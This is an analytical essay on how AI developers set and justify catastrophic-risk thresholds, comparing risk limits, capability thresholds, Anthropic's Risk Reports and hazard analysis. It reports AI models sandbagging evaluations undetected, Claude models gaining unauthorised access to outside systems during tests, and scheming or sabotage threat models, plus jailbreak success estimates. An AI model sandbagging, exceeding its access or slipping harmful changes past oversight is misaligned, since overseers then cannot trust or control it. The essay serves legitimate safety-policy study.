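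They treat automated AI research differently because it has no single route to harm. Faster progress could make cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control more likely all at once, and nothing like it has happened before. They therefore measure the speed of progress instead of expected harm, and take the number from companies' existing policies. OpenAI's threshold is progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months, while Anthropic's is twice the normal rate over a year. If "several months" means three, both amount to one extra year of normal progress, since (5 − 1) × 3/12 = 1 and (2 − 1) × 1 = 1. The common threshold is five times the trend for at least three months.

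The proposed measure of progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Mythos Preview scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index, 16 points above a model the company had released 134 days earlier. That is a rate of about 44 points a year, roughly 2.7 times the earlier trend of about 16, and it did not cross the threshold. The test covers only progress made before the new model had a chance to speed up research.

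The fivefold figure was set in advance, but it is not a limit on risk. Anterola and colleagues looked for a threshold that all three leading companies could accept under their existing policies, so it reflects what those companies had already agreed to. A regulator cannot use it to estimate how likely a disaster would be if progress went four or five times as fast.

### Can anyone estimate these probabilities?

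The main objection is that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of a rare or unprecedented event. Koessler and colleagues consider this the strongest argument against their own proposal. There have been few AI accidents to learn from, and researchers have a poor understanding of why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also divided: companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about potential attackers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that researchers have become good at writing scenarios of AI disasters but have few methods for assigning them probabilities, which makes the scenarios hard to use for setting limits.

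A limit of one in ten million a year is especially hard to check. To confirm it with 95% confidence by observation alone, a developer would need about 30 million system-years without such an event. The developer therefore has to rely on models and expert judgement, which can give false precision, as Ziosi and colleagues also point out. The developer also has an interest in a low estimate, which is easier to produce when less is known about the true probability.

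Defenders reply that a company that refuses to estimate a risk still takes it, and that a bad estimate at least gives critics something to correct. To make it harder to engineer a low estimate, Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing a scenario into stages and asking separate experts about each, so that nobody controls the final figure. *Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes that one group write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate their probability and cost. This could improve estimates for dangers that somebody has imagined. But *Dark Speculation* identifies unanticipated dangers as the central problem, and underwriters cannot assess a scenario that nobody has written.

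A rough estimate can still be useful if it is far enough from the limit. In the cyber model, unrestricted online access adds $13.6 billion a year even with the lowest figure for global cybercrime, well above the $1 billion limit. If defenders using AI cancelled out all the extra phishing and other common crime, about $18 billion of the central estimate would remain. The other assumptions could also be wrong, but only a large error would bring the estimate below the limit. For vetted customers the margin is much smaller. With the highest figure for global cybercrime the estimate is $0.63 billion, so an error of less than a factor of two could put the true figure above the limit.

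The defenders' reply is therefore convincing for clear cases but much weaker for close ones. It is weakest for limits like one in ten million, because a developer that met such a limit could hardly show that it had. Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to use indirect measures, such as capability thresholds, and later ones to move towards direct measures of risk as methods improve. Until then, Koessler and colleagues would have developers base most release decisions on what a model can do, which evaluators can measure with much less uncertainty.

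## The case for limiting capability or attacker success instead of risk

An evaluator can give an AI model a hundred hacking tasks and count how many it completes, and a second evaluator can repeat the test. Nobody can check in the same way whether the model has a one in ten million chance of contributing to a disaster this year. Many developers and researchers therefore prefer to commit to limits they can test. For most models, the limit is on what the model can do, but if a model can already do serious damage, the limit is on how often attackers get past its safeguards.

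The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by an industry group of AI developers, explains why capability thresholds have become the usual choice. The computing power used in training is the easiest quantity to measure, but a larger training run does not always produce a more dangerous model. Risk is the right quantity to limit, but developers cannot estimate it reliably. Capability is a better guide to danger than computing power and is easier to measure than risk.

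*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) argues that a numerical risk limit would be misleading, because comparing test scores with it would suggest a rigour that nobody can yet achieve. The paper instead uses the phrase "no unacceptable cyber risk" and accepts that this leaves room for interpretation. Google does estimate the harm from chemical and biological attacks in its report on Gemini 3 Pro, but it calls the estimates highly uncertain and uses them to decide which scenarios to prioritise.

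A testable commitment is also harder to escape. A developer that promises stronger safeguards once its model completes a particular task has to add them when that happens, whereas it could get around a promise to keep the risk below 0.1% by revising its estimate.

### How OpenAI and Google derive their thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the version the company applied to its models in September 2026, begins with five criteria for choosing which abilities to track. The ability must be measurable and have a plausible route to harm. That harm must be severe, impossible to cause without frontier AI, and either immediate or beyond remedy. Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI currently qualify.

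For each area, OpenAI writes a threat model and identifies which AI capabilities would make the harm meaningfully more likely. It uses these to set two thresholds. A model at the "High" threshold significantly increases an existing danger, and one at the "Critical" threshold creates a new kind of danger. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices (people with a basic technical background) meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. It is Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or can complete the whole process without human intervention. High models need safeguards before release, while Critical models also need them during development.

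Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, and the smallest set of abilities that a model would need to follow them. It calls that set a "Critical Capability Level". If every path requires an ability that the model lacks, the model should not be able to contribute much to severe harm. Google therefore treats the risk from a model below all the framework's levels as acceptable, and asks for a safety case only when a model reaches a critical level. The April 2026 version also added lower levels in some areas, to cover harm that is significant but not severe.

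Both companies test for these abilities indirectly and allow for error. OpenAI decides in advance which scores on automated tests would suggest that a model has reached a threshold, and may then commission slower studies, such as laboratory trials. It treats every result as a lower bound, because users may later find better ways to draw out the model's abilities. Google sets "alert thresholds" that a model should cross before it reaches a critical level, and may test more often if progress speeds up.

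### A worked argument from inability

Goemans and colleagues offer a template for turning such tests into a complete argument that a model is too weak to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. They separate conventional attacks from novel ones. Developers can list the conventional attacks and test the model on them, but they cannot test it on a kind of attack that nobody has thought of. For novel attacks, the developer watches for them after release, revises the safety case when one appears, and takes the model offline in an emergency. This part of the template therefore depends on oversight, although arguments from inability are supposed to hold without it.

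For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, the attacker is a "technical non-expert" who wants to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure. The question is whether the AI model could raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", a more skilled type of attacker. The developer must test at least the risk models that require the least sophisticated abilities. The argument is that an AI model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

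Evaluators cannot test the model on a real power station, so they choose proxy tasks. Goemans and colleagues suggest capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must find a hidden string of characters in a practice system. One set tests the ability to find flaws and another the ability to exploit them. To set the pass mark, evaluators measure how well non-experts and apprentices do with only an internet search. They then test the AI model, either alone or with people using it, and must show that they tried hard enough to bring out its full ability.

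Each step depends on assumptions about attackers and about the people who are supposed to be checking:

| Step | Assumption about attackers | Assumption about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Separate conventional from novel attacks | Novel attacks do harm slowly enough for the developer to react | The developer monitors for them and is willing and able to withdraw the model |
| Choose risk models | Secret attack methods would not add an easier route | Outside experts or government agencies check the list |
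| Choose proxy tasks and pass marks | Volunteers perform much as real attackers would | An outsider checks that evaluators did not pick tasks the model does badly on |
| Run the tests | Attackers cannot get much more out of the model than evaluators did | Independent reviewers read the test records |

Some of these assumptions are doubtful even for a weak model. Goemans and colleagues point out that a government might train a model further on a collection of software flaws that evaluators do not have. They suggest setting the threshold low enough to allow for this. A company that has released its model's weights to the public cannot withdraw them, so its list of threats has to be good from the start.

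### What newer models did to the argument

In 2024 Goemans and colleagues described AI systems that carry out attacks on their own as speculative. By February 2026 OpenAI was treating one of its models as High capability in cybersecurity. *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in March a general-purpose model received the corresponding safeguards for the first time. On 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for a forthcoming model, Astra.

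OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached that level. The model scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two more flaws that were previously unknown. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system, starting from an ordinary user's account.

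OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. The company could not have justified the release by arguing that the model lacked dangerous capabilities, so it relied on safeguards. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, added automated monitoring, and at first limited access for advanced security work to a small group of testers.

Inability has also become harder to prove for models that stay below a threshold. Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that the models of 2024 could sandbag (deliberately underperform on tests), but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can do so undetected when evaluators push it to evade monitoring. A low score from such a model is weaker evidence of inability than the same score would have been in 2024.

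The threshold did change how OpenAI acted. Once the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. But the framework was not ready for such a model. It required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until the company had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published between the two Astra announcements, OpenAI said it needed a broader approach and would revise the framework.

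### From safeguard tests to an estimate of risk

Even when a model is capable of serious harm, a developer can measure how hard it is to misuse. The simplest measure is how often the model refuses. In OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A refusal rate alone does not show how many attackers would succeed, because that also depends on how many times they try. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who made 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. This is not an estimate for Astra, because real attempts are not independent and other safeguards may stop the person first.

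The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* summarises an example safety case that accounts for attackers' persistence. A hypothetical developer hires a red team, testers who act as attackers, to estimate how much effort it takes to get harmful help from an AI assistant. Testing all the safeguards together is often impractical, so the team can test them separately and combine the results. The developer enters the result into an "uplift model", which also uses tests of what the assistant can do and estimates of how real attackers behave. The model estimates the risk that remains with the safeguards in place.

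A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the inputs fit together. Suppose 1,000 people a year would try to use the assistant for a serious attack. Of these, 800 would give up within a day, another 150 within two weeks, and 50 would keep going longer. With the assistant's full help, each person's chance of carrying out the attack rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. If the red team finds that getting this help takes two weeks, only the 50 most persistent people receive it.

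| Situation | People who get help | Added chance for each | Added successful attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 1,000 | 0.4% | 4 |
| Getting help takes two weeks | 50 | 0.4% | 0.2 |
| A new jailbreak cuts this to one day | 200 | 0.4% | 0.8 |
| Getting help takes two weeks, but the persistent people are also highly skilled | 50 | 3% | 1.5 |

The safeguards cut the added attacks by 95%, but a new jailbreak could undo much of that after release. The AI Security Institute therefore wants developers to keep estimating the risk, for example by repeating tests or paying people who report jailbreaks. If the estimated risk becomes unacceptable, the developer improves the safeguards or changes the terms of the release. In the example, a jailbreak left unfixed all year would raise the total from 0.2 to 0.8 attacks, but if the developer fixed it within a month, the total would be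 0.25.

The calculation is probably most useful when it starts from a tolerable number of attacks and works back to a limit on attacker success. If the developer decided to tolerate no more than 0.5 added attacks a year, it could allow at most 125 people to get help, since 125 × 0.4% = 0.5. The safeguards would have to hold until the other 875 gave up. That gives the red team a target measured in days of effort, which it can test before release and keep testing afterwards.

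But the target depends on estimates that testing cannot provide. Testers can measure how long a jailbreak takes them, but not how many people would attempt an attack or when they would give up. If the true number of attackers were 10,000, the risk would be ten times higher with the same test results. A limit on attacker success therefore lets the developer test safeguards without estimating risk, but the developer still has to estimate risk to decide how strong the safeguards should be.

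### Novice or expert?

In the last row of the table, the added risk rises from 0.2 to 1.5 attacks a year if the people who get through are experts, although the safeguards are no weaker. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reviewed AI companies' published thresholds and found that they often don't specify the user's skill. For example, a threshold might refer to a model that can automate attacks on well-defended targets, without specifying whether a novice or an expert is using it. An evaluator who then tests the model without expert users may underestimate the risk.

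Suppose, as another invented example, that an assistant searches software for unknown flaws and that only one in ten of its reports is correct. A novice cannot tell which reports are correct and gains almost nothing. An expert can check each report in an hour, and so finds a real flaw in about ten hours instead of the 100 it would take unaided.

Whether the assistant reaches a harm threshold then depends on which company's threshold applies. Magic, which develops coding models, sets its threshold at a tenfold cut in an expert's cost of finding such flaws, so the assistant would reach it. The assistant would stay below Microsoft's High threshold, which concerns attackers of low to medium skill, unless the more skilled of them could also check the reports. Google's cyber threshold refers to "sufficient uplift" without specifying who receives it, so two reviewers could reasonably disagree about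 whether the assistant reaches it.

The example also shows a weakness in the template from Goemans and colleagues. A developer who tested only the easiest risk model would find that the assistant does not help a non-expert, and might conclude that it is unlikely to help anyone else. Goemans and colleagues say future work should cover AI that makes attacks larger or more frequent as well as AI that makes attackers more skilled.

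The criticism applies to some thresholds more than others. OpenAI's biology thresholds specify a novice at the High level and an expert in part of the Critical level, and Google's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons specifies people with low to medium resources. The attacker's skill also matters less when a threshold concerns a model that can act alone, as OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold does. But the Frontier Model Forum concedes that company frameworks focus on low-skilled attackers and generally set no thresholds for highly skilled, well-funded groups, which may be able to do the most harm. It suggests these groups may gain less from AI at first.

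Jackson and colleagues also object to undefined words such as "meaningful" and "significant". OpenAI's 2023 framework had suggested a more definite threshold, a model that more than doubled an operator's productivity on key cyber tasks, but the company later dropped it. Jackson and colleagues would replace yes-or-no thresholds with Bayesian networks, which use probabilities to relate factors such as the attacker's skill and the quality of the model's output, and update those probabilities as evidence arrives. This would make assumptions about the attacker explicit, but it would also require many of the uncertain estimates that capability thresholds were meant to avoid.

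### From "below the threshold" to "safe enough"

To show that a model that stays below every threshold is safe enough to release, a developer must first argue that a model below them can't cause serious harm. Jackson and colleagues warn that thresholds built around novel, highly advanced attacks can overlook how AI changes more common ones. A model could fail a test of advanced hacking and still add a great deal of harm by making phishing easier.

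A framework may also have no threshold for a particular danger. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025 because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument entirely unpersuasive. Whoever is right, showing that a model stays below the framework's other thresholds provides no evidence about persuasion.

The developer must also show that a failed test means the model lacks the ability. If a model fails a task in ten out of ten independent trials, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. After 100 failures in 100 trials, the upper bound falls to about 3%, which might still be too high if attackers can run the model thousands of times. More trials do not help if attackers have better tools than the evaluators, or if the model is sandbagging. A threshold set well below the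 dangerous level gives some protection against all of these errors, but it also restricts some harmless models.

A correct result may no longer hold after a model's release, because users build new tools around the model. A developer that controls access can test again and add safeguards, but one that publishes the weights needs a margin large enough for every later improvement. Several risks that are each acceptable may also be unacceptable together. Goemans and colleagues' template includes a separate claim that the combined risk is acceptable, and they expect developers to rely on outside assessors, including governments, to support it.

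These arguments are fairly easy to make for a model far below every threshold, but much harder for a model just below one. For a model above a threshold, both companies rely on judgement. OpenAI's internal advisers decide whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and Google's reviewers decide whether the remaining risk is "acceptable". Neither framework quantifies those terms, and ailabwatch complains in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI's sections on safeguards generally do not say how much assurance the safeguards must provide.

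## The case for a few priority threats and reasoned judgement

OpenAI and Google both rely on judgement once a model has passed a threshold. Supporters of the third position would rely on it from the start, because they doubt that any available number or test can replace it. They think a developer should pick the few threats that could do the most damage, study each in depth, and publish its reasoning with a plain verdict such as "low". Anthropic largely takes this approach in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, and in the Risk Reports that the policy requires.

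The main reason to keep the list short is that assessing a threat in depth takes a lot of work. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed only one threat, that models already in use might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) says the work took six months, needed information from hundreds of people and produced a 60-page report on nine routes to harm. The work also revealed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed. If the team had spread those six months over 30 threats, it would have had about six days for each, and a reviewer would have learned little from the result.

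Supporters also think it is more honest to describe risk in words than in numbers when the evidence is as poor as it is for biological attacks. If a developer writes "low, but with substantial uncertainty" and explains why, readers can at least judge the argument. Such a judgement can also consider a model's abilities and safeguards together, which a capability threshold does not.

### From if-then commitments to published reasoning

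Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, consisted mainly of if-then commitments, which required Anthropic to introduce a stricter set of safeguards if a model crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic called these sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and left those above ASL-3 largely undefined until it knew more. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was still a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels".

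When it released version 3 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) said the old policy had pushed it to develop better classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous requests and replies. The company had switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025.

But the thresholds turned out to be much more ambiguous than Anthropic had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic also supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The threshold for automated research was similarly hard to assess. Two weeks before version 3 appeared, Anthropic (2026) recorded in its policy log that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but that ruling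 this out was getting harder and took more subjective assessments than it would have liked.

Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act once models reached dangerous levels, but governments moved slowly. Some of the safeguards Anthropic had in mind for later levels were probably more than any single company could implement. A report it cites, by the research organisation RAND, describes security against the most capable attackers as "currently not possible". Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) describes a collective action problem in which the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if one careful developer paused while others continued.

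Version 3 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to keep at least its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, but now only recommends that developers make a "strong argument" against catastrophic harm at each threshold. It also dropped the implied promise to pause, and introduced a roadmap of public but non-binding safety goals and a Risk Report every three to six months. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company remains free to pause.

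Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, say their first reaction was rather negative but they came to a more positive view. The old promise had an escape clause in a footnote, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They argue that honouring the promise would have made Anthropic fall behind, while using the clause would have given it an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They prefer that Anthropic drop the promise openly. Even so, they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will loosen their commitments without publishing anything like the Risk Reports. Whether it was good to exchange the promise for those reports depends largely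 on how much outsiders can learn from them.

### The February 2026 Risk Report

The first of them, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, covers all the company's models, including those it runs only internally. It has one section for each of four threats:

| Threat | What Anthropic has in mind | Rating | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes sabotage | A model with wide access inside an organisation tampers with its systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research | Very low but not negligible | 45 pages |
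| Automated research and development (R&D) | AI speeds up research so much that it upsets the balance of power or brings on other AI dangers | Very low | 5 pages |
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | Individuals or small groups with limited resources gain access to such weapons | Very low but not negligible | 17 pages |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Moderately resourced teams develop and use weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Low, but with substantial uncertainty | 7 pages |

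Each section follows the same headings: the threat model, the relevant AI models, their abilities and behaviour, Anthropic's mitigations, and the overall risk, both marginal and absolute. Anthropic then describes its plans and compares its position with its recommendations for the industry.

Anthropic's criteria for choosing threats are the expected damage, a clear role for AI, a check against history, and how little early warning the world would get. AI's role in sabotage is clear, because the model itself does the harm. The expected damage is harder to assess, because sabotage mostly works by making some later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic gives priority to versions that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by a large proportion, such as 50% or more. A 50% increase would raise a hypothetical 2% likelihood to 3%, adding half as much expected harm as there was without sabotage.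 Anthropic concludes that sabotage is nearly as serious as the catastrophes it could lead to.

Cyberattacks are not on the list. Williams and Freund note that version 3 also removed radiological and nuclear risks without explanation, and suggest that Anthropic may no longer expect these dangers to reach a catastrophic scale.

How likely sabotage is depends heavily on oversight. Anthropic considers it very unlikely if models cannot reliably do complex work and people review everything they produce, but "highly plausible" if models routinely do the work of senior engineers with very little oversight. Anthropic claims that its experience with earlier models and its training methods gave little reason to expect dangerous goals in Opus 4.6, that tests before release found none, and that the model could not undermine those tests. It also claims that the model had limited ability to reason in ways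 that its written working does not reveal, or to complete long software projects. After describing its monitoring and security, Anthropic assesses each of eight routes to harm, including hidden flaws in code and poisoned training data for future models. Critics can challenge any of these steps, which they could not do if Anthropic had published only a rating.

The other threats received much less attention, which shows that a short list does not guarantee a deep analysis of everything on it. Automated R&D has only five pages, perhaps because Anthropic thought Opus 4.6 was far from being able to automate research fully. Nine months later, the company announced that it had met its threshold for this threat.

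### How the ratings changed in August

In April, Anthropic rated the misalignment risk from a newer model, Mythos Preview, as "very low, but higher than" for earlier models. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) renamed the sabotage threat "misalignment in high-stakes settings", and the company raised the rating to "low".

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic attributed the change to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had published some of these disclosures two weeks earlier. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how Claude models reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes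 the incidents to a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment, and mentions another incident, which the AI Security Institute reported on 4 August.

Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low", but chose "low" because it had become less certain. Anthropic asked its model Claude Mythos 5 to review the draft report, with access to internal messages and documents, and the model's review described the decision as "genuinely contested inside the company".

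The August argument is structured much like one of the numerical methods. It divides the risk into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour broadly, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. For each, the risk is the probability that the misalignment exists, multiplied by the expected harm and by the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. But Anthropic describes these quantities with phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated", which cannot be multiplied. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees with the final rating but notes that a separate claim rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". If the total includes this risk, it cannot be "very low", however strong the other arguments are.

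Anthropic also corrected its February report, which had not considered the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on its models. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on those platforms. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic now says the risk at the time was low rather than very low. A search with another Claude model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

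Anthropic had analysed this threat, one of its four priorities, over 17 pages without discovering that part of the default oversight was missing. A numerical estimate based on the same assumption would have been wrong too. The correction does support regular reports, because Anthropic had published a rating that it then had to withdraw. Anthropic also acknowledged that the discovery made other, similar problems more likely.

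The rating for automated R&D rose from "very low" in February to "low" in August, according to a news report carried by the trading platform Webull. Anthropic said it was less confident than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

### What does "very low" mean?

Anthropic's policy log says Risk Reports "quantify risk", but the overall ratings are words, and Anthropic does not say what probabilities they stand for. One reader could take "very low" to mean one in 1,000 a year and another one in ten million, and both could accept the report. Readers also cannot tell whether the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold when the rating moved from "very low" to "low".

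The difference matters because Anthropic uses the ratings to justify its business. In February it concluded that its continued development and deployment of AI passed a "societal cost-benefit test" because they kept the company in a position to do beneficial work. Suppose a catastrophe would kill 100 million people. If its probability is one in 1,000 a year, the expected toll is 100,000 deaths a year. If its probability is one in ten million, the expected toll is ten. Benefits that clearly outweigh ten deaths a year might not outweigh 100,000, so readers cannot check Anthropic's conclusion without knowing roughly which probability it has in mind.

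The risk of false precision is a good reason not to give a single number, but Anthropic could add a rough upper bound, such as "probably below one in 1,000", to its verbal ratings. Critics would then have a specific claim to dispute.

Thresholds stated in words are also easy to revise. Until May 2026, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons covered AI that could "significantly help" people who wanted to make them. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic says the new wording better matches the threat it is concerned about. But its models might well have crossed the old threshold. The Next Web reports that, in August, the company said they might give significant help to the relevant attackers while remaining below the new one.

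thezvi takes such policies seriously but no longer literally, expecting companies to rewrite a threshold when a seemingly harmless model crosses it, and to act on an obviously dangerous model even if it stays below. By this account, Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good decisions about what to release. If so, the public is relying on the companies' judgement more than on their written policies.

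### Outside review

Anthropic chooses the threats, rates them and decides what to redact, which Williams and Freund say is in effect "grading its own homework". They say version 3.0 required an outside review only if the model was "highly capable" and Anthropic had significantly redacted the report. They consider "highly capable" a very high bar. Anthropic explains that no well-established organisations exist to do broader reviews. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create them, for example by committing to work with them.

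When a review takes place, the policy calls for experts who have no major conflicts of interest and who see the report with few or no redactions. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body separate from Anthropic's board, has also been able to request a review. It did not request one for the August report.

Anthropic has nevertheless arranged several reviews with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) report that METR accepts no payment for this work, although AI companies give it access to their models. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the February section on automated R&D and said it expected Anthropic to update the public report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on five passages missing from the public version and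 on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

Access was narrower for the August section on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions during the process.

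METR's next study, published in November, went much further and addressed the threshold for automated R&D. Under version 3.4, the threshold is met if AI can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for ninefold growth overall. At double speed, a year would bring two years' growth, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

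METR interviewed Anthropic staff and studied about 11 weeks of the company's internal data. Chan and Huamani report that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Readers cannot fully check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other AI developers.

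In August Anthropic said that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from the public version that Anthropic had crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

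METR's agreement about the risk is good evidence for Anthropic's judgement, although two assessors can both call a risk "low" while having quite different probabilities in mind. METR and Anthropic found it harder to agree on the threshold, which is more specific. If the threshold is met, version 3.4 requires Anthropic to pursue its goals for security and internal monitoring and to submit its Risk Reports to at least one outside reviewer, but it does not require a pause.

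## The case for starting from the whole system and its hazards

Anthropic might have found the unfiltered contractor platforms sooner if it had begun by listing everyone who used its models and how they used them. Safety engineers at the University of York would begin this way because, they argue, harm comes from a system in use, which includes staff, software, procedures and customers as well as the AI model. A developer therefore has to study the setting before it can say which threats matter, what oversight exists or how bad an accident could be.

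*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid robot that could work in a care home or a factory. Tests of the robot alone would not show which safeguard it needs, because the hazards differ between the two settings. In the care home it might have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so its designers would limit the force it can apply. In the factory the people at risk would mostly be maintenance workers, and the most important safeguard might be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach.

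### What a hazard analysis contains

A hazard is a situation that could lead to harm, such as a syringe pump delivering a drug at the wrong rate. Engineers work backwards from the hazard to its causes and forwards to its consequences. They then choose controls and record the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with those controls in place. The table applies these steps to the pump and to a company's coding agent, using mostly invented details.

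| Step | Syringe pump | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The pump delivers a drug too fast | The agent can delete customer records that have no backup |
| Cause | A valve sticks, or a nurse enters the wrong dose | Staff gave the agent more access than its task needs |
| Consequence | The patient has an overdose | The company loses the records for good |
| Control | A sensor stops the pump | A member of staff approves every deletion |
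| Residual risk | The valve and the sensor fail together | The member of staff approves a deletion without reading it |

Engineers first try to eliminate a hazard, and reduce its likelihood or severity only if they can't eliminate it. A named risk owner then decides whether to accept the residual risk or spend more on reducing it. A hazard log records these steps.

Engineers often look for hazards using a list of guidewords, such as "omission", "commission", "too much" and "other than". Suppose a monitor alerts staff when the coding agent does something suspicious. Engineers using these guidewords would consider that an alert might not arrive, might arrive when nothing is wrong, might be one of too many to read, or might go to the wrong team. All four can happen without an attacker or a misaligned model (one with goals its developers did not intend), so a threat model built around either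 could easily leave them out.

Feakins and colleagues point out that "hazardous event", a standard term in safety engineering, means much the same as "threat model" does in AI safety. The main difference is that AI developers usually begin with someone or something that might cause harm, whereas hazard analysts begin with the harm and look for anything that could lead to it, including a system that works as designed in the wrong setting. Hazard analysis is less well suited to attackers because they, unlike a sticking valve, can study a sensor and look for a way around it. Safety cases and security cases have historically belonged to separate fields.

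### Severe harm without a schemer

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. One step in the argument is that people under default oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a misaligned model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to do so. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, looked for counterexamples to this step. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost Britain alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012 faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

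Only the CrowdStrike failure would count as severe under the $1 billion threshold the reviewers adopted. In both cases, though, one bad change got past the ordinary checks and reached a powerful system without anyone having to hide anything. These were accidents, while DeepMind was writing about deliberate harm. But if a careless change can get through, a model might get a harmful one through by making it look careless, probably without exceptional stealth.

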